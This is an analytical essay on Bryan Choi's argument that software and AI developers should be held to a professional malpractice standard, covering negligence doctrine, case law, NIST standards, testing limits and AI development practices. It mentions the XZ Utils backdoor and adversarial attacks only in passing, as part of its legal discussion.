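# Bryan Choi's professional malpractice standard for software and AI developers

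## What does malpractice law change, and why have courts refused to apply it to programmers?

Professional malpractice is the part of American negligence law under which patients sue doctors and clients sue lawyers. It holds defendants to the accepted practices of their profession, whereas ordinary negligence law lets the jury decide what was reasonable. US courts have almost always refused to apply it to software developers. Bryan H. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that they should. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he applied the same analysis to AI developers but concluded that they should face strict liability for now, and later either the malpractice standard or ordinary negligence. Choi is writing about malpractice by developers, not by doctors or lawyers who rely on AI tools and whose professions the law already recognises.

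Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take the care the law requires. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law will compensate the injury. Kaner, a Californian lawyer and certified quality engineer, gives an example in the 1996 article *Computer Malpractice*. A software support adviser tells a caller to replace her video card, when she has actually set one of the program's display options wrongly. The advice is bad, but that alone doesn't make it negligent. It starts to look negligent if the adviser had a database of common problems, the caller's description was specific enough to find the answer there, and most advisers would have looked. The caller would still have to show that she bought the card because of the advice and that it cost her something.

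Strict liability is one of two alternatives to negligence. It makes defendants pay for harm they caused even if they weren't careless. Courts apply it mainly to unusually dangerous activities, which in 1938 could still include flying.

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective product, and it depends more on the product than on its makers' conduct. In a design-defect case, the plaintiff ordinarily has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury (Musser 2025, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*).

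### Reasonable care and customary care

Choi's argument is mostly about breach, particularly who decides how much care was enough. In an ordinary negligence suit, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the circumstances.

Choi illustrates this with an example in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, a 2021 column for computer scientists in Communications of the ACM. A homebuyer sues a home inspector for failing to disclose a serious defect in the house. The inspector offers as evidence that he followed the industry's standard checklist. The jury may give the checklist some weight, but it may also decide that the checklist is deficient and find the inspector negligent. Otherwise, a whole industry could avoid liability for an obviously careless practice because it was customary.

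Malpractice law holds a doctor to customary care, meaning the practices that peers in the same field accept. A doctor who followed those practices wins, even if every juror thinks them foolish. Choi insists that the standard is the custom itself, not what an "ordinary reasonable professional" would do, because asking what a reasonable doctor would do would let jurors judge the practices for themselves again.

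The contrast is probably less sharp in practice than textbooks suggest. Musser describes professional custom as creating a presumption of reasonableness, which juries may override in exceptional circumstances. Choi also cites Philip Peters's 2000 argument that courts were quietly drifting back towards reasonable care even for doctors.

### The rules that come with customary care

Once a court treats a defendant as a professional, several other rules change too. The most familiar is that the plaintiff normally needs expert testimony to establish the profession's customs, since jurors do not know the customs of surgery or trial practice. The exception is a lapse that anybody could recognise. In Fuller's summary of *Rosemann v. Sigillito*, a 2015 appeal under Missouri law, a man sued his former lawyer, who had since lost his licence. The client lost without a trial because he had named no expert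 by the time the pre-trial exchange of evidence closed.

In many states, a malpractice claim cannot even go ahead without a certificate of merit, a statement of support signed by a member of the profession. "Custom" can also include minority schools of thought, so a doctor may defend a treatment that most colleagues dislike if a recognised minority accepts it.

Those three rules mostly help defendants. The next two help plaintiffs, and for software they would change a great deal.

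One is that professionals cannot use a contract to waive their liability for malpractice. Kaner remarks that as a California attorney he could face disciplinary charges for even attempting to put such a clause into a client's contract. Software vendors do it all the time. Musser reports that their licences routinely disclaim liability and that courts routinely enforce the disclaimers, even when the customer had no chance to bargain. (Choi states the ban on waivers flatly. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, is a little more cautious and treats such disclaimers as usually suspect.)

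The other is an exemption from the economic loss rule, which ordinarily stops people from suing in negligence when they have lost only money, without bodily injury or property damage. The rule would apply to Kaner's caller with the needless video card, and to a company whose computers went down for a week. Much software can cause only financial loss, so Musser thinks the rule gives its developers something close to immunity. The suits that courts have allowed tend to involve bodily injury or machinery, such as a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart or a truck that stalled in an open intersection. The rule varies by state. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal court examined the rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not bar the claims on its face.

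Malpractice claims are exempt from this rule because a professional usually promises careful effort rather than a result, and the client cannot inspect the work. Musser thinks both points fit software well, because no developer can promise code without bugs and most customers never see the source code. But the exemption has a limit that Musser says Choi and others overlook. For purely financial harm, professionals are liable only to their clients and to a narrow group of third parties for whose benefit they acted.

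### Deference or a higher duty?

Malpractice law can seem stricter on professionals because they are expected to know more. Kaner took this view, writing that professional standards are "much higher and much better documented" than ordinary ones, which makes a breach easier to prove.

Choi regards this as a basic misconception about the doctrine. The reasonable care standard already takes account of what a defendant knows and can do, so a jury will expect more of a trained inspector than of a friend who looks round the house. If malpractice law meant only that a doctor must match the average doctor, it would add nothing to ordinary negligence, and courts might as well drop it, as some scholars have proposed. On Choi's account, malpractice law adds deference to the profession, which sets the standard that the court enforces. That standard may be higher or lower than a jury's.

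Courts defer to a profession's own standards to guard against hindsight bias. Some patients die and some clients lose however good the work was, and jurors who start from the bad outcome will find fault too easily. Medicine and law had little standing and plenty of infighting when courts developed the doctrine, so deference was not a reward for prestige. Choi admits that members of a self-governing profession may keep quiet about one another's failures.

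Choi seems to have the stronger argument on breach. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit made the same point in a 1989 case about computer consultants, writing that plaintiffs have a harder time proving that a defendant fell below a professional standard than below the ordinary one. Kaner's instinct still has some merit when the accompanying rules are considered. A developer who became a professional would get a more favourable test at trial, but would lose the protection of the licence terms and the economic loss rule, which now keep most cases from reaching trial. Kaner adds that malpractice plaintiffs can sometimes sue after the deadline for other claims, avoid an arbitration clause or collect punitive damages.

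### Programmers in court

In 1979, a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice," which it assumed would impose greater liability. Chatlos Systems had bought a computer from National Cash Register after a salesman studied its business and recommended the machine, but several of the promised functions never worked. The court held the seller liable for breach of contract. In a footnote rejecting the new tort, it reasoned that technical complexity and importance to business did not justify greater liability. *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (Scott, 2008) places the case among a few early, unsuccessful attempts to hold software vendors liable.

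The same court, the United States District Court for the District of New Jersey, issued the leading refusal thirteen years later in *Hospital Computer Systems, Inc. v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). A company that developed and managed the hospital's computer system sued it for breach of their agreement, and the hospital counterclaimed for malpractice, among other claims. New York law governed, so the federal judge had to predict what New York's courts would do. The hospital's only support was a precedent from Indiana and the argument that computer consultants are professionals in the same sense as doctors, lawyers and architects.

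The judge answered with a list. "A profession is not a business", New York's highest court had written in 1974, and it had gone on to name the features that mark a profession out:

- extensive formal training
- a licence to practise
- a code of ethics well above the norms of the marketplace
- a system of discipline for members who break the code
- a duty to put social responsibility before financial reward
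- an obligation to behave honourably even outside work

The District Court tied this trait test to trust. Licensing and a demanding code lead clients to trust professionals more than ordinary sellers. Where no such code binds a person, that extra trust is unwarranted and the law adds no extra duty. Computer consultants lacked the traits, so the malpractice claim failed, though the hospital could still pursue its contract claims, including one for the cost of a replacement system. The prediction about New York also looks sound, since a state appeals court there rejected a malpractice claim against computer consultants in the same year.

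The 1989 Eighth Circuit case *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* is a counterexample. Diversified Graphics had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it choose an in-house computer system that would require only minimal training. The client won damages for negligence and breach of fiduciary duty, according to the opinion on Leagle. On appeal, the firm argued that nobody had defined the professional standard it had allegedly breached. The judges found one in the firm's own practice guidelines, which incorporated standards from the accountants' national institute.

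Courts and commentators disagree about how much *Diversified Graphics* proves. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), a federal court in Minnesota rejected Monsanto's request to hold a software company to a professional standard over late and incomplete work. It distinguished *Diversified Graphics* as a case about accountants, whom Missouri law already recognised as professionals. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, objects that the Eighth Circuit relied on the firm's superior knowledge of computer systems and was looking for the standard of "a computer systems consultant". Tobey is right about the wording, but the rulebook that gave the standard its content came from accountancy, and an ordinary software house would have had nothing like it. The defendant in the New York appeal was the same firm, by then renamed Ernst & Young, and the court held that its work as the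 client's accountant made no difference.

Choi goes further than these cases allow when he writes in his Communications of the ACM column that "every court to consider this question" has refused to recognise software developers as professionals. Kaner counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits, depending on what one is willing to include. He considered only the Indiana precedent unambiguous. In that case, *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), a firm took on a custom system knowing that it lacked the skill to build it. His next was *Diversified Graphics*. Tobey adds a 2002 case in which a Delaware court allowed a malpractice claim under Tennessee law.

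The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "professional" is read strictly. The Indiana court referred to people with skill in their "respective trades or professions", and the Eighth Circuit used similar language. An older Restatement rule likewise requires pilots, electricians and plumbers to use the normal skill of their trade. Courts can apply that rule to programmers, so these plaintiffs could win without a ruling that programming is a profession. Even so, saying that "every" court has refused is too strong, because the Eighth Circuit wrote of a professional standard for a computer consultant. The judge in *Superior Edge* more cautiously said that the "overwhelming majority" of courts have refused.

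Programmers can still be sued for negligence when courts refuse to apply malpractice law to them. Kaner describes a Wang Laboratories repairman who, while trying to fix a clinic's computer, used its last backup disk and corrupted it, destroying five years of medical and accounting records. The court let the clinic sue for ordinary negligence.

Computing has since acquired some of the missing traits. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, approved a major revision of its code of conduct in 1992, the year of the *Hospital Computer Systems* ruling, and Texas announced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2012. Courts have hardly changed their position. Two years after the Texas announcement, the court in *Superior Edge* relied on Missouri's general practice of reserving professional negligence for licensed fields. In November 2025, Musser still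 named the lack of formal licensing requirements as a primary barrier to malpractice claims against developers.

Choi thinks the field has been wrong to pursue this list of traits. He traces the list to sociologists of the early twentieth century, who were trying to distinguish medicine, law and the clergy from ordinary occupations. Later sociologists complained that such lists only described whoever already had professional status. Many occupations have since acquired the traits without persuading a court to recognize them as professions, and doctors and lawyers came under malpractice law before their schooling and ethics took their modern form. Choi would have judges ask instead whether the work relies on judgment because the science is uncertain, whether serious failures are unavoidable, and whether society needs the work done anyway.

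## Why does Choi think software developers should count as professionals?

Choi begins *Software as a Profession* by asking what an engineer owes the law when software kills someone. He thinks courts and legal scholars have avoided the question by turning to immunity, strict liability or cyber insurance, which don't require them to work out what careful programming involves. He argues that "the hazards of the practice," rather than any admirable quality of programmers, justify deferring to developers' own customs.

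Choi first has to reject the trait test. In his Communications of the ACM column, he quotes a later critic's complaint that the early sociologists of the "gentlemanly" occupations had become "the dupe of established professions". A list of doctors' traits will naturally pick out doctors, but it doesn't explain why a jury should defer to a doctor's habits and not to a programmer's. Judges first deferred to doctors before medicine had settled schooling or an enforced code, so if those traits were the reason for deference, those judges had no reason to defer.

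The American Law Institute adopted the traits in its latest Restatement of Torts, arguing that clients of professionals run special risks that contracts can't control well. Choi calls this circular. His objection seems a little hasty, since a client who can't check the work does run such a risk, and a licence is some evidence that somebody has checked the person doing it. This risk is a reason to let clients sue despite what their contracts say, but it doesn't explain why the profession's customs should bind the jury, which for Choi is the main purpose of the professional label.

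### The three-condition test

Choi's three conditions for professional status are unavoidable failure, uncertain science and social need. All three concern the work rather than the person doing it, and each serves a different purpose.

Unavoidable failure matters because it exposes competent people to lawsuits. Doctors treat patients who will probably die, and lawyers defend clients whom juries will probably convict. Barbers don't ordinarily injure anyone, so a competent barber has little need for a special defence.

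Choi would have courts defer to custom where the science is unsettled, because experts looking at the same case can reasonably choose differently. The court would compare the defendant's choice with the full range that peers would accept. Electricians and plumbers also know a great deal that jurors don't, but they largely agree on how to prevent fires and floods, so when a house burns down, there is much less doubt about which safety principles the electrician should have followed.

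Tiger keepers do not count as professionals because their work does not meet a social need. Keeping tigers is dangerous and unpredictable, but most people would lose nothing if lawsuits made it too expensive, whereas if lawsuits drove out doctors, the patients with the worst prospects would lose care first. Choi suggests that similar reasoning could apply to clergy, teachers, firefighters and police.

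In *AI Malpractice*, Choi finds a precedent for these conditions in the Restatement of 1938, which classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity subject to strict liability. Its drafters reasoned that pilots couldn't control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, that an aircraft out of control could do serious harm, and that flying was not yet common or essential. Choi argues that if such an activity becomes essential while remaining dangerous and hard to control, courts should move it from strict liability to the malpractice standard.

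On Choi's account, an occupation keeps its professional status only as long as the uncertainty, the danger and the need last. He says courts have "deprofessionalized" architects and engineers by letting juries second-guess expert opinion.

Some software may not meet the condition of social need. A hospital can hardly function without software, but nobody's life depends on a photo filter. Choi may have begun with a narrower claim, since his *Curriculum Vitae* lists talks from the first half of 2019 called "The Case for Cyber-Physical Professionals" and "The Case for Safety-Critical Software Professionals". In the 2021 column, he answers worries about variety by saying that customs can differ between, say, databases and software that controls machinery, and that courts can decide case by case who belongs to the profession, as they have with dentists and nurse practitioners. This answer addresses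 differences in method better than differences in importance, although medicine also includes less essential work, such as cosmetic surgery.

### Why testing can't show that a program is safe

Choi claims that, partly for arithmetical reasons, any software system of real complexity will contain undetected faults, however carefully its developers design and test it.

A control path is one route through a program's instructions, from start to finish. Programs branch: if the customer has an account, do this, otherwise do that. A fault can occur at any point on any path, and it may appear only when earlier steps have left the program in some unusual state. Each independent yes/no branch doubles the number of paths, so a program with n of them has 2ⁿ paths. Thirty branches give

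2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

or about 1.07 billion paths. A computer running a thousand tests a second would need about twelve days to try each path once. With sixty branches it would need more than 36 million years. In real programs some branches depend on others, which reduces the count, but large programs have far more than sixty branches, and loops add further paths.

Testers therefore often measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Coverage can be high even when most paths are untested. In the thirty-branch program, one test could take the "yes" side of every branch and another the "no" side. Together they would run all the code but leave 1,073,741,822 paths untested.

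Running a line of code once doesn't show that it is correct, either. Suppose a line divides a ward's costs by its number of patients. It works until someone enters a ward with no patients, when the program tries to divide by zero. If the programmer forgot to write a check for empty wards, coverage won't reveal the omission, because it counts only lines that exist. Developers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which avoids the counting problem, but the specification may itself be wrong.

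All this supports Choi's claim about unavoidable failure, but it supports his claim about uncertainty less strongly. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load either, yet they agree on how strong to make it. Choi also has to show that software experts have no such agreement about how much care is enough.

### Half a century of official standards

His best evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for weights and measures. Choi (2025) recounts in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that Congress told the agency in 1965 to develop uniform federal standards for computing equipment. The agency published only 27 in the first ten years, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. Over the next decade it issued 97 more and tried to standardise how people develop software.

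Programmers largely ignored the advice. In 1976 NIST issued detailed instructions for documenting each stage of a project. Six years later it held a workshop on the instructions and admitted that many software users had never heard of them. The more common view among attendees was that documentation wasn't suited to standardisation and that following the instructions produced nothing useful.

In 1983 NIST recommended that developers write a full testing plan before they wrote the code. Planning everything first suits conventional engineering, but in software it typically led to delays, cost overruns and features that didn't meet users' needs. Commercial firms that ignored the federal standards beat government projects on cost and quality. Even in the 1983 guideline, NIST let the plan's contents depend on each project's budget, size and importance, and conceded that no single technique "can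 guarantee correct, error-free software". In a 1980 guide for individual programmers, it had written that there was no clear-cut answer to when one has tested enough.

NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards. Six of the nine that Choi counted as still in force concern cryptography. He considers encryption an exception because an encryption algorithm performs one mathematical function and experts can compare candidates for strength and efficiency. Nobody has a comparable measure for the quality of a hospital's records system.

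Newer guidance is looser still. Under NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, organisations assess themselves and choose their own targets. One control it refers to calls for fixing vulnerabilities within "organization-defined response times", so each organisation sets its own deadline. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends good practices, such as code review and testing for vulnerabilities, but doesn't specify how to do them or which are compulsory. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a 2025 draft by Booth, Ogata and colleagues, remains voluntary for bodies outside government.

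Legislators have nonetheless treated such documents as a test of care. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business can defend itself against a data-breach suit by showing that its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Choi thinks this makes little sense, because a company can adopt the framework without changing anything it does.

The standards may be weak because industry wants them weak. Choi reports that Microsoft led the work on the Secure Software Development Framework to head off more rigid alternatives. He replies that federal law still allows NIST to write its own standards where private ones are missing or unsuitable, and that NIST's software standards were already vague when it had the most influence. The second point is stronger. NIST did try to prescribe good practice in those early years, and developers found that the prescriptions got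 in the way, which is hard to explain by lobbying alone.

But the same record creates a difficulty for the malpractice standard. Choi complains that the frameworks make wrong answers "vanishingly rare", and customary care could do the same. If experts can't agree on how much testing is enough, and a minority school of thought counts as custom, a careless developer may well find an expert who accepts what he did. Choi answers that software experts would define a minimum level of competence as well as a range of acceptable practices. His argument requires that experts can recognise bad work even though their field is unsettled enough that juries should defer to them. Medicine seems to meet both conditions, but commentators still disagree about whether anyone can identify even that minimum in software.

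### When a profession protects its own

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi responds to the worry about a "conspiracy of silence" among colleagues by arguing that the alternatives are worse. He says that when nobody can evaluate a professional's judgment objectively, the malpractice standard lets courts impose some accountability without an all-or-nothing rule. That is a fair answer when experts don't know which method is safer, but not when they know and keep using the less safe one.

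*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) describes how blood banks were slow to adopt safety measures. Where courts class blood processing as a medical service under the professional standard, a blood bank has a complete defence if it followed federal and industry standards. But the industry didn't commonly use a cheap way of eradicating hepatitis B from plasma until the early 1980s, although researchers had developed it in the late 1960s. Blood bank leaders later played down the risk of catching AIDS from transfusions and resisted screening and testing.

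Several courts responded by holding blood banks to ordinary reasonable care, which let jurors reject standard industry practice. Others, including the supreme courts of Colorado in 1992 and Illinois in 1996, kept the professional standard in name but ruled that following industry practice did not conclusively prove due care. Choi links the move to ordinary care with improvements in the science. He thinks the second group probably ruled as it did because of evidence that the industry had deliberately ignored available safeguards.

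In medical malpractice generally, the retreat from custom that Philip Peters described in 2000 has not reversed. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that moves away from strict reliance on custom. Choi's theory can explain some of this shift, because it predicts that courts will defer less as a science matures. But much of medicine is still uncertain, and a court that stops deferring to doctors on a question that divides experts has rejected Choi's reason for deference. It would have no better reason to defer to programmers. Developers might then gain professional status when it no longer helps them much at trial.

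### Should the law or the institutions come first?

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, accepts much of Choi's aim but thinks he leaves out most of what makes a profession work. Under her proposal, AI engineers would need standardised training and a licence to build commercial AI products. They would also have to follow technical and ethical standards written by their peers. Professional tribunals would investigate complaints and could end engineers' careers.

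Sharma's example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks, and later studies found basic errors in how they had trained or tested the tools. Hospitals were already using tools that none of the studies considered ready for patients. Under Sharma's scheme, those errors would be malpractice, and an engineer would have a professional reason to refuse an employer who wanted to release the tool anyway. She argues that a change in the standard of care "on its own is unlikely to reform AI development practices", because it creates neither governing bodies nor a culture of responsibility.

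Choi argues that courts must recognise software developers as professionals before a code of ethics can have much legal effect. Computing societies have assumed that a stronger commitment to ethics will persuade courts to recognise them, which he calls "exactly backward" in the Communications of the ACM column. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury that finds developers' conduct unreasonable needn't consider whether it was ethical. Once courts recognise a profession, evidence of custom decides the case, so a code that shapes custom also shapes the legal duty. The reviewer of *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, agrees that recognition would help people pushing for better AI design, since their principles would gain legal weight.

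Choi's version works only if the professional code reflects and guides what practitioners actually do. A code that everybody ignores isn't a custom, even if a court recognizes it. Something has to get developers to follow the code, and Sharma at least says what that would be. The early history of medicine shows that courts can defer to an occupation before it has settled institutions, but not that their deference produced those institutions.

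Sharma treats the lack of agreed standards as a reason to professionalise, hoping that professional bodies will force the discipline to mature. But NIST also tried to bring order to software practice, with far more expertise than most regulators, and failed. Licensing would remove one cause of that failure, since competitors could no longer ignore the rules, though it wouldn't supply knowledge that the experts lack.

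The dispute is sharpest over open-source software, which anyone may copy and volunteers often maintain. XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, was one man's unpaid hobby project. A pseudonymous contributor spent two years earning trust, gained the power to change the code in 2023, and planted a backdoor in an update in February 2024. Another volunteer noticed it by chance before it spread widely. A licensing scheme for people who build commercial products would not have covered anyone involved.

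In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi would define software professionals by the work they do rather than by formal accreditation, so an unpaid maintainer could qualify. He concedes that many contributors can't pay damages or are beyond a court's reach, but he hopes the risk of liability would discourage casual amateurs and professionalise the maintainers who do most of the work. The article keeps his earlier argument about software but relaxes it slightly for donated code, for which he would also accept liability only for gross negligence, meaning a failure to avoid obviously bad practices. He describes both this and the customary care standard as a "heightened threshold" compared with ordinary negligence. Yet he insists elsewhere that customary care is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care, so the description is hard to reconcile with that claim and suggests he expects customary care to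 be easier on developers in practice.

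## Does the argument carry over to people who build AI?

Choi thinks the argument carries over only in part. In *AI Malpractice*, he finds that AI developers meet the conditions of uncertain science and unavoidable failure, though less clearly than software developers do. In 2024 he doubted that society needed AI developers' work enough to justify deferring to them.

### How much judgment does building a model take?

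Programmers work from the top down, deciding what a program has to do and then writing each line to carry out part of that plan. Early AI developers did the same. The makers of Mycin, a system for diagnosing blood infections, interviewed experts and turned what they learned into rules. Choi sees no real difference between this work and other software development.

Modern AI developers set up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rule by which the finished network tells a cat from a dog. If the network does badly, the developer changes the settings or the data and trains it again. Choi concludes that a court would have fewer human decisions to examine than with a large conventional program, and that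 experts are more likely to agree about them.

One decision is the architecture, meaning how the network's parts connect and how many layers it has. In theory the options are endless, but developers mostly copy what has worked before. For smaller datasets, Choi lists convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for language. For the enormous text collections used to train models such as ChatGPT, developers use transformers.

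Developers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. One of them is the learning rate. The usual training method, gradient descent, measures the network's error, or loss, and moves each weight w in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − (learning rate × slope of the loss at w)

Suppose the loss is w², so the best weight is zero and the slope is 2w. If w starts at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. A learning rate of 1.1 moves it to −1.2, then 1.44, and the error grows at every step.

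No theory precisely predicts the best settings for a real network, and trying them all is impractical. Developers rely on trial and error, which is why they call the work an art. Choi still thinks the range of sensible choices is narrow. He cites Bergstra and Bengio's 2012 finding that most hyperparameters matter little for most datasets, as well as newer methods that tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. But the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which he also cites, says networks often benefit from tuning forty or more hyperparameters.

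Much of the human work in AI goes into preparing data. Labelling means attaching the right answer to each example, such as "cat" for a photograph or a box around a pedestrian. People who invent their own labels are inconsistent and tend to write "bird" when "sparrow" would be more useful. ImageNet's creators built a collection of over 14 million images by starting from an existing hierarchy of terms and asking the public for pictures that fitted it. Cleaning means fixing duplicates, typos and mismatched units. Choi considers most of this work routine and expects standard labels and certified datasets to remove much of the remaining guesswork. He is more wary of data augmentation, in which developers enlarge a small dataset with altered copies of its examples, because careless alterations can introduce errors.

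Standard labels won't settle every question about data. Choi also discusses critics who argue that police records reflect biased policing and that nobody should use them to predict crime, however clean they are. Machine learning experts could agree on every technique and still disagree about whether to use those records.

Choi contrasts AI with software most sharply on testing. An AI developer typically trains a model on 50 to 80 per cent of the data and tests it on the rest, which produces a score that others can compare. The developer still has to choose the right score. If five scans in a hundred show a tumour, a model that labels every scan healthy is 95 per cent accurate, but its recall, the share of tumours it finds, is zero.

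Choi thinks these scores are informative because a neural network is a continuous function. A small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output, so testing a sample of inputs gives some information about the inputs in between. In an ordinary program, one untested path can fail even when all the similar ones work.

Continuity supports less than Choi needs, because a continuous function can still be extremely steep. Attackers can make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image in ways people barely notice. Choi acknowledges such attacks and reports that models often do worse in use than in testing. His more modest claim, that AI testing offers more objective evidence of care than software testing, seems right.

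A larger gap in the argument is that nearly all of Choi's evidence for convergence concerns how to make a model perform well. In a negligence case, a court would need to know how much testing is enough before release, and engineers who use identical learning rates can disagree about that. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) left open whether the field would find common ground.

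### Which harms are unavoidable?

Choi sorts the harms from AI outputs into a table. The rows are accidents, intended harms, and misuse by others that the developer could have foreseen. The columns are harms from incorrect outputs and harms from outputs that accurately repeat an existing social pattern.

| | Incorrectness | Perpetuation of existing patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Self-driving collisions | Recommendation algorithms |
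| Intent | Deepfake pornography | Discriminatory profiling |
| Foreseeable misuse | Adversarial attacks | Plagiarism |

A self-driving car may crash because it failed to detect an object. Choi argues that some unintended failures like this are inevitable because a model only approximates the world. The world also changes after training, and a medical system trained in a wealthy hospital may do badly in a poor one. Credit scoring can cause a different kind of harm, because the scores can reinforce existing inequality even if every prediction about who will repay is correct.

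Only some of the cases in this table support treating AI developers as professionals. Car crashes fit the condition of unavoidable failure well. The maker of an app for deepfake pornography could avoid the harm by not making the app. The harm from an accurate credit score comes from its accuracy, so better science wouldn't prevent it, and engineers have no special expertise on whether a lender should use the score. Choi concedes that developers could avoid some of these outcomes, especially the intended ones, and leaves separating foreseeable from unforeseeable harms to later work.

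Choi also suggests that "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce, might count as intended harm, as might cases where a developer knowingly exaggerates what a model can do. For hallucinations, that seems right only if the company oversells the model's reliability. Otherwise a hallucination looks more like the car crash.

### Early aviation and the verdict

On judgment and harm, Choi thinks the case for treating AI developers as professionals is a closer call than it is for software developers, but "still leans in favor for now". His doubts about social need then change his immediate conclusion.

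In 2024 Choi saw AI mostly as an enhancement to existing services. Going without a doctor or a lawyer causes acute hardship, but he thought few people would suffer that way without deep-learning models. Communities had banned some systems, notably facial recognition. In a 2023 Pew survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Choi also took the small number of AI specialists as a sign that society did not yet depend on them.

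Some of the field's leaders had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and others had asked for a pause in development. Choi asks whether courts should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its most prominent members believe self-governance cannot work.

Choi compares AI to early aviation, which the 1938 Restatement classed as "ultrahazardous." People already saw the promise of flying, but lawmakers still made operators pay for the harm from crashes. Choi would treat AI the same way until it proves indispensable.

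Choi argues that courts should apply strict liability for now. Once AI work becomes part of ordinary life, he would have them move to the malpractice standard for those aspects on which experts still disagree and developers must use their discretion. Where experts can agree on baseline standards across broad areas of the work, courts can return to ordinary reasonable care. Sharma describes Choi as sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers, which is a fair summary of his present view but omits that he would have courts use one later.

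The aviation analogy supports the first stage, leaving strict liability, better than the second, replacing it with deference to custom. According to a 1951 Vanderbilt Law Review article that Choi cites, strict liability for air carriers was disappearing as the technology developed and flying became safe. Because flying did not stay dangerous, its history is a precedent only for the first stage.

### The three conditions in late 2026

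Choi reached his verdict in 2024. The application of his conditions to late 2026 that follows is not his own.

Choi's account of judgment is the most outdated part of his argument. His *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he first presented *AI Malpractice* in March 2021, which may explain why so much of it concerns labelled data. He describes training without full labels as an active research area that was becoming more common but was not yet mainstream. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a different process for language models. Developers first pretrain a model on text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards some outputs over others, to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

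The old rule of thumb Choi quotes, that human-like performance takes ten million labelled examples, has little bearing on how developers build today's leading models. Developers have also largely settled on transformers over recurrent networks for language. His discussion of labels still applies to narrower systems, such as those that classify medical scans, and his points about tuning, data cleaning and separate test data still hold.

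Reinforcement learning adds judgments that Choi's list mostly lacks, such as which behaviour to reward and how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness when a request is risky. These choices may matter more now than when he wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly coinciding with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The condition of uncertain science is therefore probably easier to meet now than in Choi's account.

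Agreement among experts has not arrived as neatly as he hoped, either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

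loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Kaplan replied that the measure is excellent for research but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Ivanov found some evidence for this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which studied reasoning models that anyone can download. He estimated that, with perplexity held constant, their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. He was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' private models.

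This dispute shows less disagreement than it might seem to. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, and experts can disagree about how to rank models while agreeing that a particular precaution is essential. But Choi expected AI's numerical scores to make consensus easier, and in this case leading developers disagree about what a precise number is useful for.

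Testing has a similar difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885).

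The researchers chose questions on which failure would be surprising, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, but they show that a developer could report a high accuracy score for a model that many users would find unreliable. Choi could fairly answer that the researchers could measure the problem, which software testers usually can't do. Once such a test is widely available, failing to run it may become a lapse that a jury can judge without much deference.

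On social need, Choi's description of AI as only beginning to enter common use is out of date. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. The 1938 Restatement said that aviation was not yet "either a common or an essential means of transportation", so common use might be enough under that wording. Choi's condition is stricter. He wants courts to separate vital services from those that are "merely profitable", and the number of users doesn't show whether a service is vital.

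General-purpose models make it hard to decide whether a developer's work is essential. A hospital may come to depend on the same model that other people use to write birthday poems. If need depends on the use, the developer's work is essential for one customer and optional for another, although the developer trained the model only once.

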